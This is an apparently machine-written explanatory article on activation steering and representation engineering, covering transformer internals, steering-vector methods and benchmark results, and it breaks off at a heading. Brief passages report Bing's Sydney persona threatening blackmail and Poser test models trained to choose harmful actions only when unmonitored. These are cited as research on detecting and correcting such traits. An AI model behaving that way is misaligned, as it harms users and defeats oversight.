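# Activation steering and representation engineering, and what happens when only the last token is changed

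## How a language model turns a prompt into text

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering some of the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. How far a change spreads depends on the order in which the model computes these numbers and on which of them it uses to compute others. Both are determined by the transformer, the standard design for language models.

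### Tokens

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German sentence whose 12 words are split into 27 tokens.

Their running example is the prompt "So long and thanks for", which has five tokens. In their illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to its probability, and appends it to the text. If it picks "all", the model next runs on six tokens and gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program appends its next pick and repeats the process. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds, and the input to each round is the prompt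 plus everything the model has produced so far. The same process answers questions, because answers are probable continuations of questions, especially after the model has trained on many questions with their answers.

### Layers and the residual stream

Inside the model every token becomes a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The model looks up the row for token $w_i$ in a large table $E$, the embedding matrix, and in the simplest designs adds a second vector $P$ that marks the token's position:

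$$x_i = E[w_i] + P[i]$$

Each token's vector has 512 numbers in the original transformer of 2017, 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3 and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3 and 126 in the Llama model.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$, then the layer performs two additions, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write as

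$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The first term added, attention, depends on the vectors of tokens 1 to $i$. The second comes from a small feedforward network (the MLP) that uses only token $i$'s vector. Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formula leaves out.

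Researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream, and the value of that total at a particular layer is an activation. The prompt "So long and thanks for" has five residual streams, one per token, and each has one activation per layer. Every layer adds to the stream, so adding a steering vector (a direction chosen to change the model's behaviour) is the same kind of operation that a layer performs.

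According to Jurafsky and Martin, each stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the top layers, because training optimises its top layers to predict it.

### Attention

Of all the parts of a layer, only attention carries information from one token's stream to another's. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

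$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query belongs to the position that is collecting information. The keys determine how much it collects from each position, and the values are what it collects. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position up to and including $i$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum), divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

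$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose that at the token "for" the scores for the five positions were 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 (invented numbers). The weights would be about 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18, so "thanks" would have about half the weight in the average computed at "for". A layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads per layer. The model joins their outputs, multiplies by one more matrix to restore the original length, and adds the result to the stream.

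The condition $j \le i$ in the sum prevents each position from using information from later ones. During training the model processes all positions of a text at once, so without this condition it could copy the next word instead of predicting it. A mask usually enforces the condition by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that softmax gives it a weight of zero. The textbook gives two example sentences: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "wide". Someone who reads the whole sentence knows whether "it" is the chicken or the road. In a left-to-right model, the activations at "it" are identical in the two sentences at every layer, because the texts are identical up to that point. Any computation that settles the reference must therefore happen at later positions.

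Under the same rule, changing the activation of the last token in a prompt does not affect the activations of any earlier token, while changing the activation of the first token can affect those of all the others.

### From the last position to the next token

After the top layer, the model has one finished vector for each of the five tokens. It needs only one of them to continue the text. The last component of the model, the language modeling head, takes the top-layer vector at the final position $N$, here the vector above "for", and compares it with every token in the vocabulary:

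$$u = h_N^{(L)} E^\top, \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

The entries of $u$ are the logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and $y$ holds the probabilities. Many models reuse the embedding table $E$ for this step, as the formula does, so the logit of "all" is the dot product of the final vector with the table's row for "all". The vectors above "So", "long", "and" and "thanks" can also be turned into predictions, which training uses, but generation doesn't need them because the text already contains the next word at those positions.

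The earlier tokens still affect the prediction. At each layer, the stream above "for" takes in information from the streams of the four tokens before it, and those streams have taken in information from the tokens before them. Everything in the prompt that affects the next token does so through this one vector.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a model leans towards a behaviour by giving it multiple-choice questions and subtracting the logit of one answer token from the logit of the other. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the example above, "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33 are about 0.29 apart in logits. Tan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because softmax is nonlinear, so they expected logits to vary more linearly with the activations.

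### The key-value cache

To generate the sixth token, the model needs a query from only the newest position, but it needs keys and values from all the positions before that token. The older keys and values never change, because the mask prevents later tokens from affecting them. *Caching*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's library for running transformers, describes the standard way to use this fact. The program stores the keys and values of every processed token in a key-value cache, separately for each layer, and reuses them in every later round. With the cache, the attention computation for each new token grows in proportion to the text's length instead of with its square.

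The cache also gives a single edit a lasting effect. Suppose an engineer adds a vector to the activation of "for" as it enters layer 15 of a 32-layer model. The keys and values of "for" at layers 1 to 14 are already in the cache and don't change. From layer 15 upwards, the model computes them from the altered stream and caches the results. The final vector above "for" also changes, which changes the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the program then picks "all" and runs the model on it without an edit. At layer 15 and above, the model compares the query of "all" with the altered key of "for" and draws on its altered value. It does the same for every later token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread as vertical, through the later layers, and horizontal, into future tokens.

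Belitsky and colleagues edit the cached keys and values directly, after the model has processed the prompt. By then the model has finished its computation at the last prompt token, so editing that token's cache entry cannot change the prediction made there. They therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, whose computation uses the edited entry. Editing the activation itself while the model is processing the last prompt token does not require an extra token, because the edit affects the first token of the answer.

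Later tokens can attend to an altered cache entry, but its influence depends on the attention weight it receives, which may be small. Some models also have sliding-window layers, which keep entries for only a fixed number of recent tokens. During a long answer, these layers eventually drop the edited token's entry, although tokens that attended to it earlier may still carry some of its effect.

### The chat template

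"So long and thanks for" is plain text. A chatbot's input is a conversation, with messages from a user, replies from the assistant and often general instructions from the developer, but the model still receives it as one sequence of tokens. A chat template is the set of rules that turns the conversation into that sequence. It inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Templates differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts instruction markers around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B's labels each speaker's turn.

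Most templates also end with a few tokens, called the generation prompt, that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may keep writing the user's message, because that is also a plausible continuation. In one common format, the user's message "Can I ask a question?" is followed by an end-of-message marker, a start-of-message marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. The line break is then the last prompt token, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from it. Belitsky and colleagues take their steering vectors from this position, which they also describe as typically the last token of the generation prompt.

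Some templates, however, add no generation prompt. In Mistral's format, for example, the prompt ends with the marker that closes the user's message, so the last token is still formatting. A developer can also write the opening of the answer for the model to continue, for instance to force a reply in a particular data format, and then the last prompt token belongs to that opening.

Where the template supplies the last token, that token is the same in every conversation, so its embedding contains no information about the request. If its activations in later layers differ between a question about cooking and a question about explosives, attention must have brought in that difference from earlier tokens, apart from any effect of the prompt's length.

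### Concepts as directions

So far an activation is a list of several thousand numbers with no evident meaning. Steering depends on an idea about how such lists encode meaning, the linear representation hypothesis. In the informal statement of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, it is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a space of representations. Zhu and Zhu write it as a sum:

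$$h_i = \sum_c \beta_{i,c}\, r_c + \epsilon_i$$

Each $r_c$ is a unit vector whose direction represents a concept, $\beta_{i,c}$ measures how strongly the concept is present at token $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the remainder that the chosen concepts don't explain. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of $h_i$ with $r_c$ roughly recovers the coefficient. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn that has large components along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". On this view, reading a concept means measuring the activation along a direction, and changing it means adding more of that direction. A direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for changing it, so Park and colleagues define the hypothesis separately for measurement and intervention.

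The linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and its versions differ greatly in strength, partly in how many concepts they cover. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Steering a particular behaviour requires only that this behaviour be one of the features that are approximately directions.

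A second question, and a more troublesome one for steering, is which inputs a direction holds for. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), which studies models that process images, defines this precisely by dividing all inputs into subsets, such as pictures of written digits and pictures of raised fingers. A model is locally linear if linearity holds within each subset, and globally linear if it holds across all inputs together. A locally linear model can therefore use one direction for the step from "two" to "three" in digits and a very different direction for the same step in fingers.

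Recent work on language models points to something between global directions, which all inputs share, and local ones. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of seven models, compared a single shared set of directions with a version in which each input could stretch or shrink them. Stretching and shrinking improved the reconstruction of meaning in all seven models, but the reconstruction collapsed when each input could turn the directions more freely. If that is right, one direction can serve many prompts, but the amount of it that matters varies between prompts. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) moves further towards the local view. It divides the activation space into regions, each with a few directions of its own, and finds that concepts with no single global direction often show up as several neighbouring regions.

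*From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering needs only approximate or local linearity, provided that adding a vector at some places in the model has a predictable effect. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that if a concept's representation varies with the input, no single vector can suit every context, so the intervention should be computed separately for each one. These positions are compatible, because local linearity can explain why a vector works on prompts like those it came from but gives no reason to expect it to work on different ones.

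## What representation engineering and activation steering are

Representation engineering includes both reading and changing a model's activations along the direction that represents a concept. Activation steering means changing the activations this way while the model runs.

The wider field is named after *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues. They divide it into representation reading, which locates a model's representation of a concept, and representation control, which modifies it. Their experiments on honesty do both. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements, and used the difference in its activations to obtain a direction that distinguished the two cases with over 90% accuracy on new examples. For reading, they scored every token of an answer along this direction, added up the scores from the middle 20 layers, and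 used the total as a lie detector. It flagged lies, but also passages that only discussed the consequences of lying. For control, they added the direction to the activations or subtracted it. After subtraction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain placed the highest mountain in the United States.

Zou and colleagues also count a kind of training as control. They train small extra matrices, called low-rank adapters, until the model's activations resemble steered ones. An engineer can then merge the matrices into the model's weights. The merged model runs with no further edit, so this method is representation engineering but not activation steering.

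Other papers define these terms differently. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, use "activation engineering" to mean modifying activations at inference time, when the model is being used rather than trained, which is the same as activation steering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, treat "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for one family of techniques. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note the same overlap in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. They define representation engineering as manipulating representations to control behaviour, which excludes studies that only read them, and they prefer this name because it also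 covers changes to weights. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, and *REVEAL* (2026) still use the two-part meaning, dividing the field into reading and control.

The most common form of steering adds a multiple of one vector at chosen places:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ in } T$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ the strength, $\ell$ the layer and $T$ the set of tokens to edit. The field's founding papers differ on all four.

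### The founding papers

Researchers were editing activations before the terms "representation engineering" and "activation steering" existed. Turner and colleagues trace the practice to the Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020, which used a separate classifier to change activations so that the generated text was more likely to have a desired attribute.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, wanted to show that a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed, already contains the information it needs to produce a chosen sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to search for a single vector that made the sentence as probable as possible when added to the activations. They then gave the model only a beginning-of-sentence token and the vector. When they added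 the vector in layer 6 at every step, the output scored 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. When they added it only at the first step, the output still scored 99.8.

The prompt in this experiment is one token long, so its first token is also its last. The result is therefore an early example of an edit at the last prompt token determining a whole sentence. But Subramani and colleagues optimised each vector for its own sentence, and a direction for some general behaviour may not affect as much of the text that follows.

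*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, used steering to change a model's behaviour, whereas earlier work had used it to reproduce sentences. A model may represent the correct answer internally and still give a false one, and the paper aimed to correct this. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head to predict whether an answer was true, and selected the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. Their method shifts the outputs of those heads at every token the model generates.

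Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at a single layer, scales the difference, and adds it to the residual stream at the start of the user's prompt. The difference has only as many token positions as the steering prompts, so the edit is applied to the first few tokens and none of the generated ones. Steered with "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

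Turner and colleagues hoped to use steering to bring out abilities that prompts do not. They imagine a model trained on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It would correctly assign a low probability to eloquent mathematical writing, so perhaps no prompt would produce it. But the model may have mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, and steering might activate them at the same time. Their experiments cover topic, sentiment and toxicity, and do not test this example.

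Zou and colleagues had a broader purpose, which they call top-down transparency. Much interpretability research starts with single neurons and circuits, but they start with patterns of activity across many neurons, and use control partly to check their interpretation of those patterns. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 35.9% without control, 42.4% with a fixed vector and 47.5% with the adapters. It scored 54.0% when they computed a new vector for each input by running that input under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, but this took more than three times the computation. They added these input-specific vectors at every third layer from layer 10 upwards. Their general formula for adding a vector does not specify which tokens to change, while the adapters are trained by comparing activations only at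 the tokens of the response.

Many later studies build on Contrastive Activation Addition, a method from Panickssery and colleagues (the first author is often cited as Rimsky). They tested whether steering works on safety-relevant behaviours in chat models that had already been safety-trained. To reduce noise, they averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs instead of using one, and they added the resulting vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt. The seven behaviours included refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes by the developers).

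In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. A system prompt (the developer's general instructions) that asked for the behaviour raised it to 0.79 alone and to 0.93 when combined with the vector. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

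### Steering and its neighbours

Suppose a developer wants a model to talk about weddings, a topic Turner and colleagues used in many of their tests. The developer could ask for this in the prompt, but would then control only the words, and the model would compute the resulting changes to its activations. With steering, the developer sets those changes directly. Zhu and Zhu present a method between prompting and steering, which steers a short initial span of tokens and then stops. Later tokens can only attend to the results of the edit, much as they attend to a prompt.

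Fine-tuning on wedding stories would change the model's weights, which would affect its behaviour on every later input. Weight editing also changes the weights, but it uses a formula instead of training. Decoding methods raise or lower the scores of candidate tokens after the last layer.

Activation patching looks the most like steering. The developer runs the model on a text about weddings, records an activation, and substitutes it for an activation in a different run. The substitution carries over everything the recorded activation encoded, including grammar and position in the text, and erases the original activation. Steering instead adds a vector to the existing activation. Wehner and colleagues exclude patching from representation engineering because it replaces representations completely. Researchers use patching mainly to find out which activations matter for an output.

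### Hard cases

**A vector stored as a bias.** Many components of a model compute $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a fixed list of numbers. If an engineer adds $\alpha v$ to the output at every token, the result is

$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

A model with the new bias $b + \alpha v$ and no steering produces the same numbers as the steered model. *Inference-Time Intervention* stores its shift this way, and Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". The two methods differ only in whether an engineer saves the new bias, which edits the model's parameters, or adds the vector at run time, which is steering.

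Adding a steering vector is equivalent to adding a bias only if the same vector is added at the same strength at every token. A bias therefore can't reproduce an intervention on the last token alone, because it applies equally at every position.

Weight editing and activation steering also overlap when the goal is to remove a direction. Wehner and colleagues describe a weight edit that replaces a matrix $W$ with $W - vv^\top W$, where $v$ has length one. For any input $x$, the new matrix returns $Wx - v(v \cdot Wx)$, which is the old output without its component along $v$. Computing $Wx$ and removing that component at run time gives the same result.

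A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that an engineer places before the user's tokens, where the model would normally receive word embeddings. As in steering, the model is frozen and the vectors can take any value, so they need not match any word. However, soft prompts pass through all the layers as extra tokens, whereas steering changes an intermediate activation of an existing token. Wehner and colleagues exclude soft prompts, and Turner and colleagues list them separately.

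Where the edit is made does seem to matter in practice. When Subramani and colleagues added their vectors to the embeddings instead of a middle layer, the BLEU score fell from 100 to 34. This is indirect evidence, since they shifted existing embeddings rather than inserting new positions.

**Representation fine-tuning (ReFT).** This method trains an edit to chosen activations and leaves the model's weights frozen. *HEFT* (2025) gives the formula of its best-known version as

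$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top\big(W R h + b - R h\big)$$

The matrix $R$ reduces the activation $h$ to a few coordinates. $W$ and $b$ compute new values for those coordinates, and $R^\top$ maps the difference between the new and old values back into the full activation space. If $W$ is the identity matrix, $WRh$ and $Rh$ cancel and the formula becomes $h + R^\top b$, where $R^\top b$ is an ordinary steering vector, the same for every input. With any other $W$, the added vector depends on the input.

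The edit that ReFT makes is a generalised form of steering. Its training is closer to fine-tuning, because it fits the edit to examples of wanted outputs, and nobody needs to know what the learned coordinates represent. Wehner and colleagues place ReFT on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning. A method can be trained and still count as steering, so training by itself does not exclude ReFT. Subramani and colleagues also found their steering vectors by gradient descent.

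### Why people want it

Steering needs little data. Activation Addition can work with two prompts, Zou and colleagues found 5 to 128 examples enough for most of their tasks, and most papers in the survey by Wehner and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000. Computing a vector by averaging or subtracting activations requires only running the model, so any machine that can run the model can compute the vector. This can be only modestly faster than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector, and ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune on 1,000 examples.

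The edit is also reversible because it leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can use the vector for one request and not for the next. The developer can also adjust the vector's strength by degrees, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. But the output may not change gradually as the strength increases. When Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment, nothing changed at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, and at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty".

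Researchers who study how models work value steering mainly as a causal test, because a direction may track a concept without the model using it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard classification method, best predicted which of two situations was more pleasant, but adding or removing it hardly affected the model. The difference in means did best across all the tests combined. Turner and colleagues also regard a successful steering vector as causal evidence, but only for the range of contexts in which someone has tried it.

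It is less clear whether steering controls behaviour better than its alternatives. Wehner and colleagues collected published comparisons and concluded that representation engineering tends to beat prompting, fine-tuning and decoding methods. But of the 87 papers in their publication statistics, 60 focused on improving a method and only 3 on evaluating existing ones. The comparisons probably overstate steering's advantage, because researchers with a new method have less reason to tune competing methods well.

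Turner and colleagues themselves doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, and consider fine-tuning more flexible. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell the use of their models over the internet generally do not provide.

### Uses in AI laboratories

Because these methods require access to a model's internals, the laboratories' own work is informative. Of the papers Wehner and colleagues collected up to August 2024, only Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet involved experiments on a leading proprietary model.

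Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is about the character of chatbots, which can shift without warning. In one of its examples, from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. The researchers' summary reports directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The procedure starts with only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and the vector it produces is a difference in means.

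Anthropic's researchers use these vectors for both halves of representation engineering. They monitor how a model's personality fluctuates in use, and they predict and control shifts in it. Adding a vector with a negative strength suppresses the trait, and the textbook suggests doing this when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait.

Later work from Anthropic maps many personas in several openly available models and finds one direction, the "Assistant Axis", that is associated with helpful, professional behaviour. Movement along this axis can indicate that a model has drifted out of its usual role.

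Researchers normally extract trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, changed substantially when it was extracted under prompts that gave the model other personas. A vector from the default assistant may therefore work less well for monitoring and steering when the model adopts another persona.

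## How a steering direction is found

Most of the steering vectors described so far are calculated using the difference in means, which *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the most established way to construct one. A researcher first has to choose which examples to compare, which layer to use and which token's activation to read.

### Difference in means

To find a direction for corrigibility, Panickssery and colleagues start from a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang. They append the letter of the corrigible answer to one copy of the question and the other letter to a second copy, so the two texts differ in a single token. Because the texts share their topic, wording and length, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what these contribute, but it does not cancel the difference between the letters. If the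 corrigible answer were always A, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B", so Tan and colleagues randomise which letter goes with the behaviour.

The researcher runs the model on both texts, records the residual stream at one layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracts. Averaging over all the pairs in the dataset $D$ gives the vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \big[ a_\ell(x, y_+) - a_\ell(x, y_-) \big]$$

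Here $x$ is the question, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$.

Researchers usually choose the layer by testing several. Panickssery and colleagues steered with a vector from each layer and looked for the largest effect on held-out questions. The best layer was 13 or one close to it in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they plotted the activations of their examples, those with the behaviour began to form a separate cluster from those without it about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the clusters appeared abruptly at layer 10.

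Two numbers per activation are enough to show the calculation. Let the examples with the behaviour (the positives) have activations (3,1) and (2,2), and those without it (the negatives) have (1,0) and (0,1). Then

$$\mu_+ = (2.5,\ 1.5), \qquad \mu_- = (0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = (2,\ 1)$$

Subtracting pair by pair gives the same answer, since (3,1) − (1,0) and (2,2) − (0,1) are both (2,1). Swapping the partners gives (3,0) and (1,2), which also average to (2,1). The pairing therefore doesn't change the result, but it helps keep the two sets alike in everything except the behaviour. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves the negative (1,0) onto the positive (3,1). Many researchers first rescale the vector to length one, here about (0.89, 0.45), so that the strength alone determines the size of the edit.

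If the two sets differ in something besides the behaviour, the vector includes that difference too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. They computed each vector as the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts. The result pointed largely towards the topic. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale with a maximum of 2. To correct this, they find the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts, and keep only the part of the vector that lies along them. This version scored 0.543 with the same biased examples.

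### Alternatives to the average

**Principal components.** Zou and colleagues also start from differences between pairs of activations, but they scale each difference to length one and find the first principal component, the line along which the scaled differences vary most. This assumes that the behaviour causes more of that variation than anything else does. The line doesn't show which direction means more of the behaviour, so they use labelled examples to decide.

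The result depends on the order of subtraction because standard principal component analysis first removes the average difference. If every difference ran from negative to positive, this could remove most of the behaviour too. In the small example, both differences are (2,1), so nothing would be left. Reversing every second difference, as Zou and colleagues do for behaviours such as honesty, avoids the problem and recovers the direction (2,1). The result also depends on the pairing. Swapping the partners and reversing one difference gives about (0.85, 0.53), which is five degrees away from the difference in means.

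**Linear probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation $h$ whether the behaviour is present. It usually computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h)$, where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The researcher then uses the trained weights $w$ as the steering vector. This assumes that the direction that best separates the examples is also the right one to steer along.

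In the small example, the two coordinates add up to 4 for both positives and to 1 for both negatives, so a maximum-margin classifier would give the direction (1,1). Moving the negative (0,1) across the gap in that direction takes it to (1.5, 2.5), where the coordinates add up to 4 but the point is not between the two positives. Adding the difference in means instead takes it to (2,2), which is one of the positives.

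Something similar may happen in real models. *Inference-Time Intervention* used probes to choose which attention heads to steer, but compared several directions for shifting their outputs, each at its best strength. The score, which is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the difference in means.

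**Gradient descent.** A researcher can also skip the comparison of activations, write down a wanted output $y$, and adjust the vector until the model is likely to produce it:

$$\max_v \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\ h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

Subramani and colleagues found their sentence vectors by optimising them to raise the probability of a chosen text. The assumption is that the text represents the behaviour, and that the vector will not raise its probability through some accidental feature of the text.

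*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* trains each vector on one prompt. The training can raise the probability of a target text, lower it, or raise one text's probability while lowering another's. This is useful for models that misbehave only on rare inputs, because too few of those inputs may be known to build a contrasting dataset. One example is Poser, a set of test models, some of which were trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Poser's creators tried contrastive activation addition using only prompts on which the models behaved well, but the models chose harmful actions both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. The best vector trained on just one such prompt caused harmful choices when added and mostly prevented them when subtracted, although results varied greatly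 with the training prompt.

**Sparse autoencoders.** The methods above all start from a behaviour that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a large collection of directions, which researchers label afterwards. It is a small network trained to reproduce a model's activations after converting them into a longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few may be active at once:

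$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many of the features to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and penalises using many features, which is meant to make each feature represent one concept. Each feature's column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction that can serve as a steering vector.

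A researcher can find the features that matter for a behaviour by reading labels written by a language model or by comparing two contrasting sets of examples. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two existing rules for making this comparison. The first scores each feature by the gap between its averages on the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances. The second computes the difference in means and keeps only its largest and smallest entries, which removes most of the features.

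The method fails if the autoencoder never learned the relevant feature. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. In another case, autoencoders trained on a chat model with ordinary pretraining text did not find the model's refusal direction.

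### How the methods compare

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. It measured detection as the probability that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any one rating is low.

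| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
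| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improves detection but doesn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues think shallow feature labels explain part of the autoencoders' poor result. Their own method, ReFT-r1, also uses gradient descent, but it trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. The failure of the plain trained vector therefore doesn't rule out gradient descent in general. None of the methods steered as well as a written instruction.

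The ranking of these methods is not settled. Xenos and colleagues used the same benchmark to test a version of principal component analysis that keeps several components of the target concept's own activations. It scored higher than the difference in means on Qwen3-8B (0.49 against 0.41) and Gemma 2 9B (0.53 against 0.48).

Two methods can also give very different directions with similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference-in-means vectors with first principal components. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart (cosine similarity −0.54), yet their effects on behaviour differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The paper concludes that the data do not determine a unique steering direction. However, two vectors that both had little effect would also look equivalent, so the comparison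 is informative only where the effects are strong.

### Reading and writing

When researchers find a steering vector by comparing activations, they choose which tokens to read the activations from. They choose separately which tokens to apply the vector to. For example, they can read activations at only the last token and apply the vector at every token, or do the reverse.

Reading at the last token makes sense because only its activation can depend on the whole text. Zou and colleagues read there by default when they look for a concept, but for behaviours such as honesty they read at every token of the response. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead trains a probe on activations averaged over the response. Because the method steers one token at a time, the direction must also separate individual tokens, and the paper confirms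 that it does.

| Method | Where it reads | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Answer letter or word | Last token |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Answer letter | Every token after the prompt |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | Last token of question and answer | Every generated token |
| Xenos and colleagues | Average over the prompt | Every generated token |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Average over the response | Tokens that fall on the wrong side of a threshold |

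Researchers may compute a vector from the last token's activations but add it to every token of the answer. Tan and colleagues' method is the only one in the table that changes activations at the last token alone.

### Which token to read

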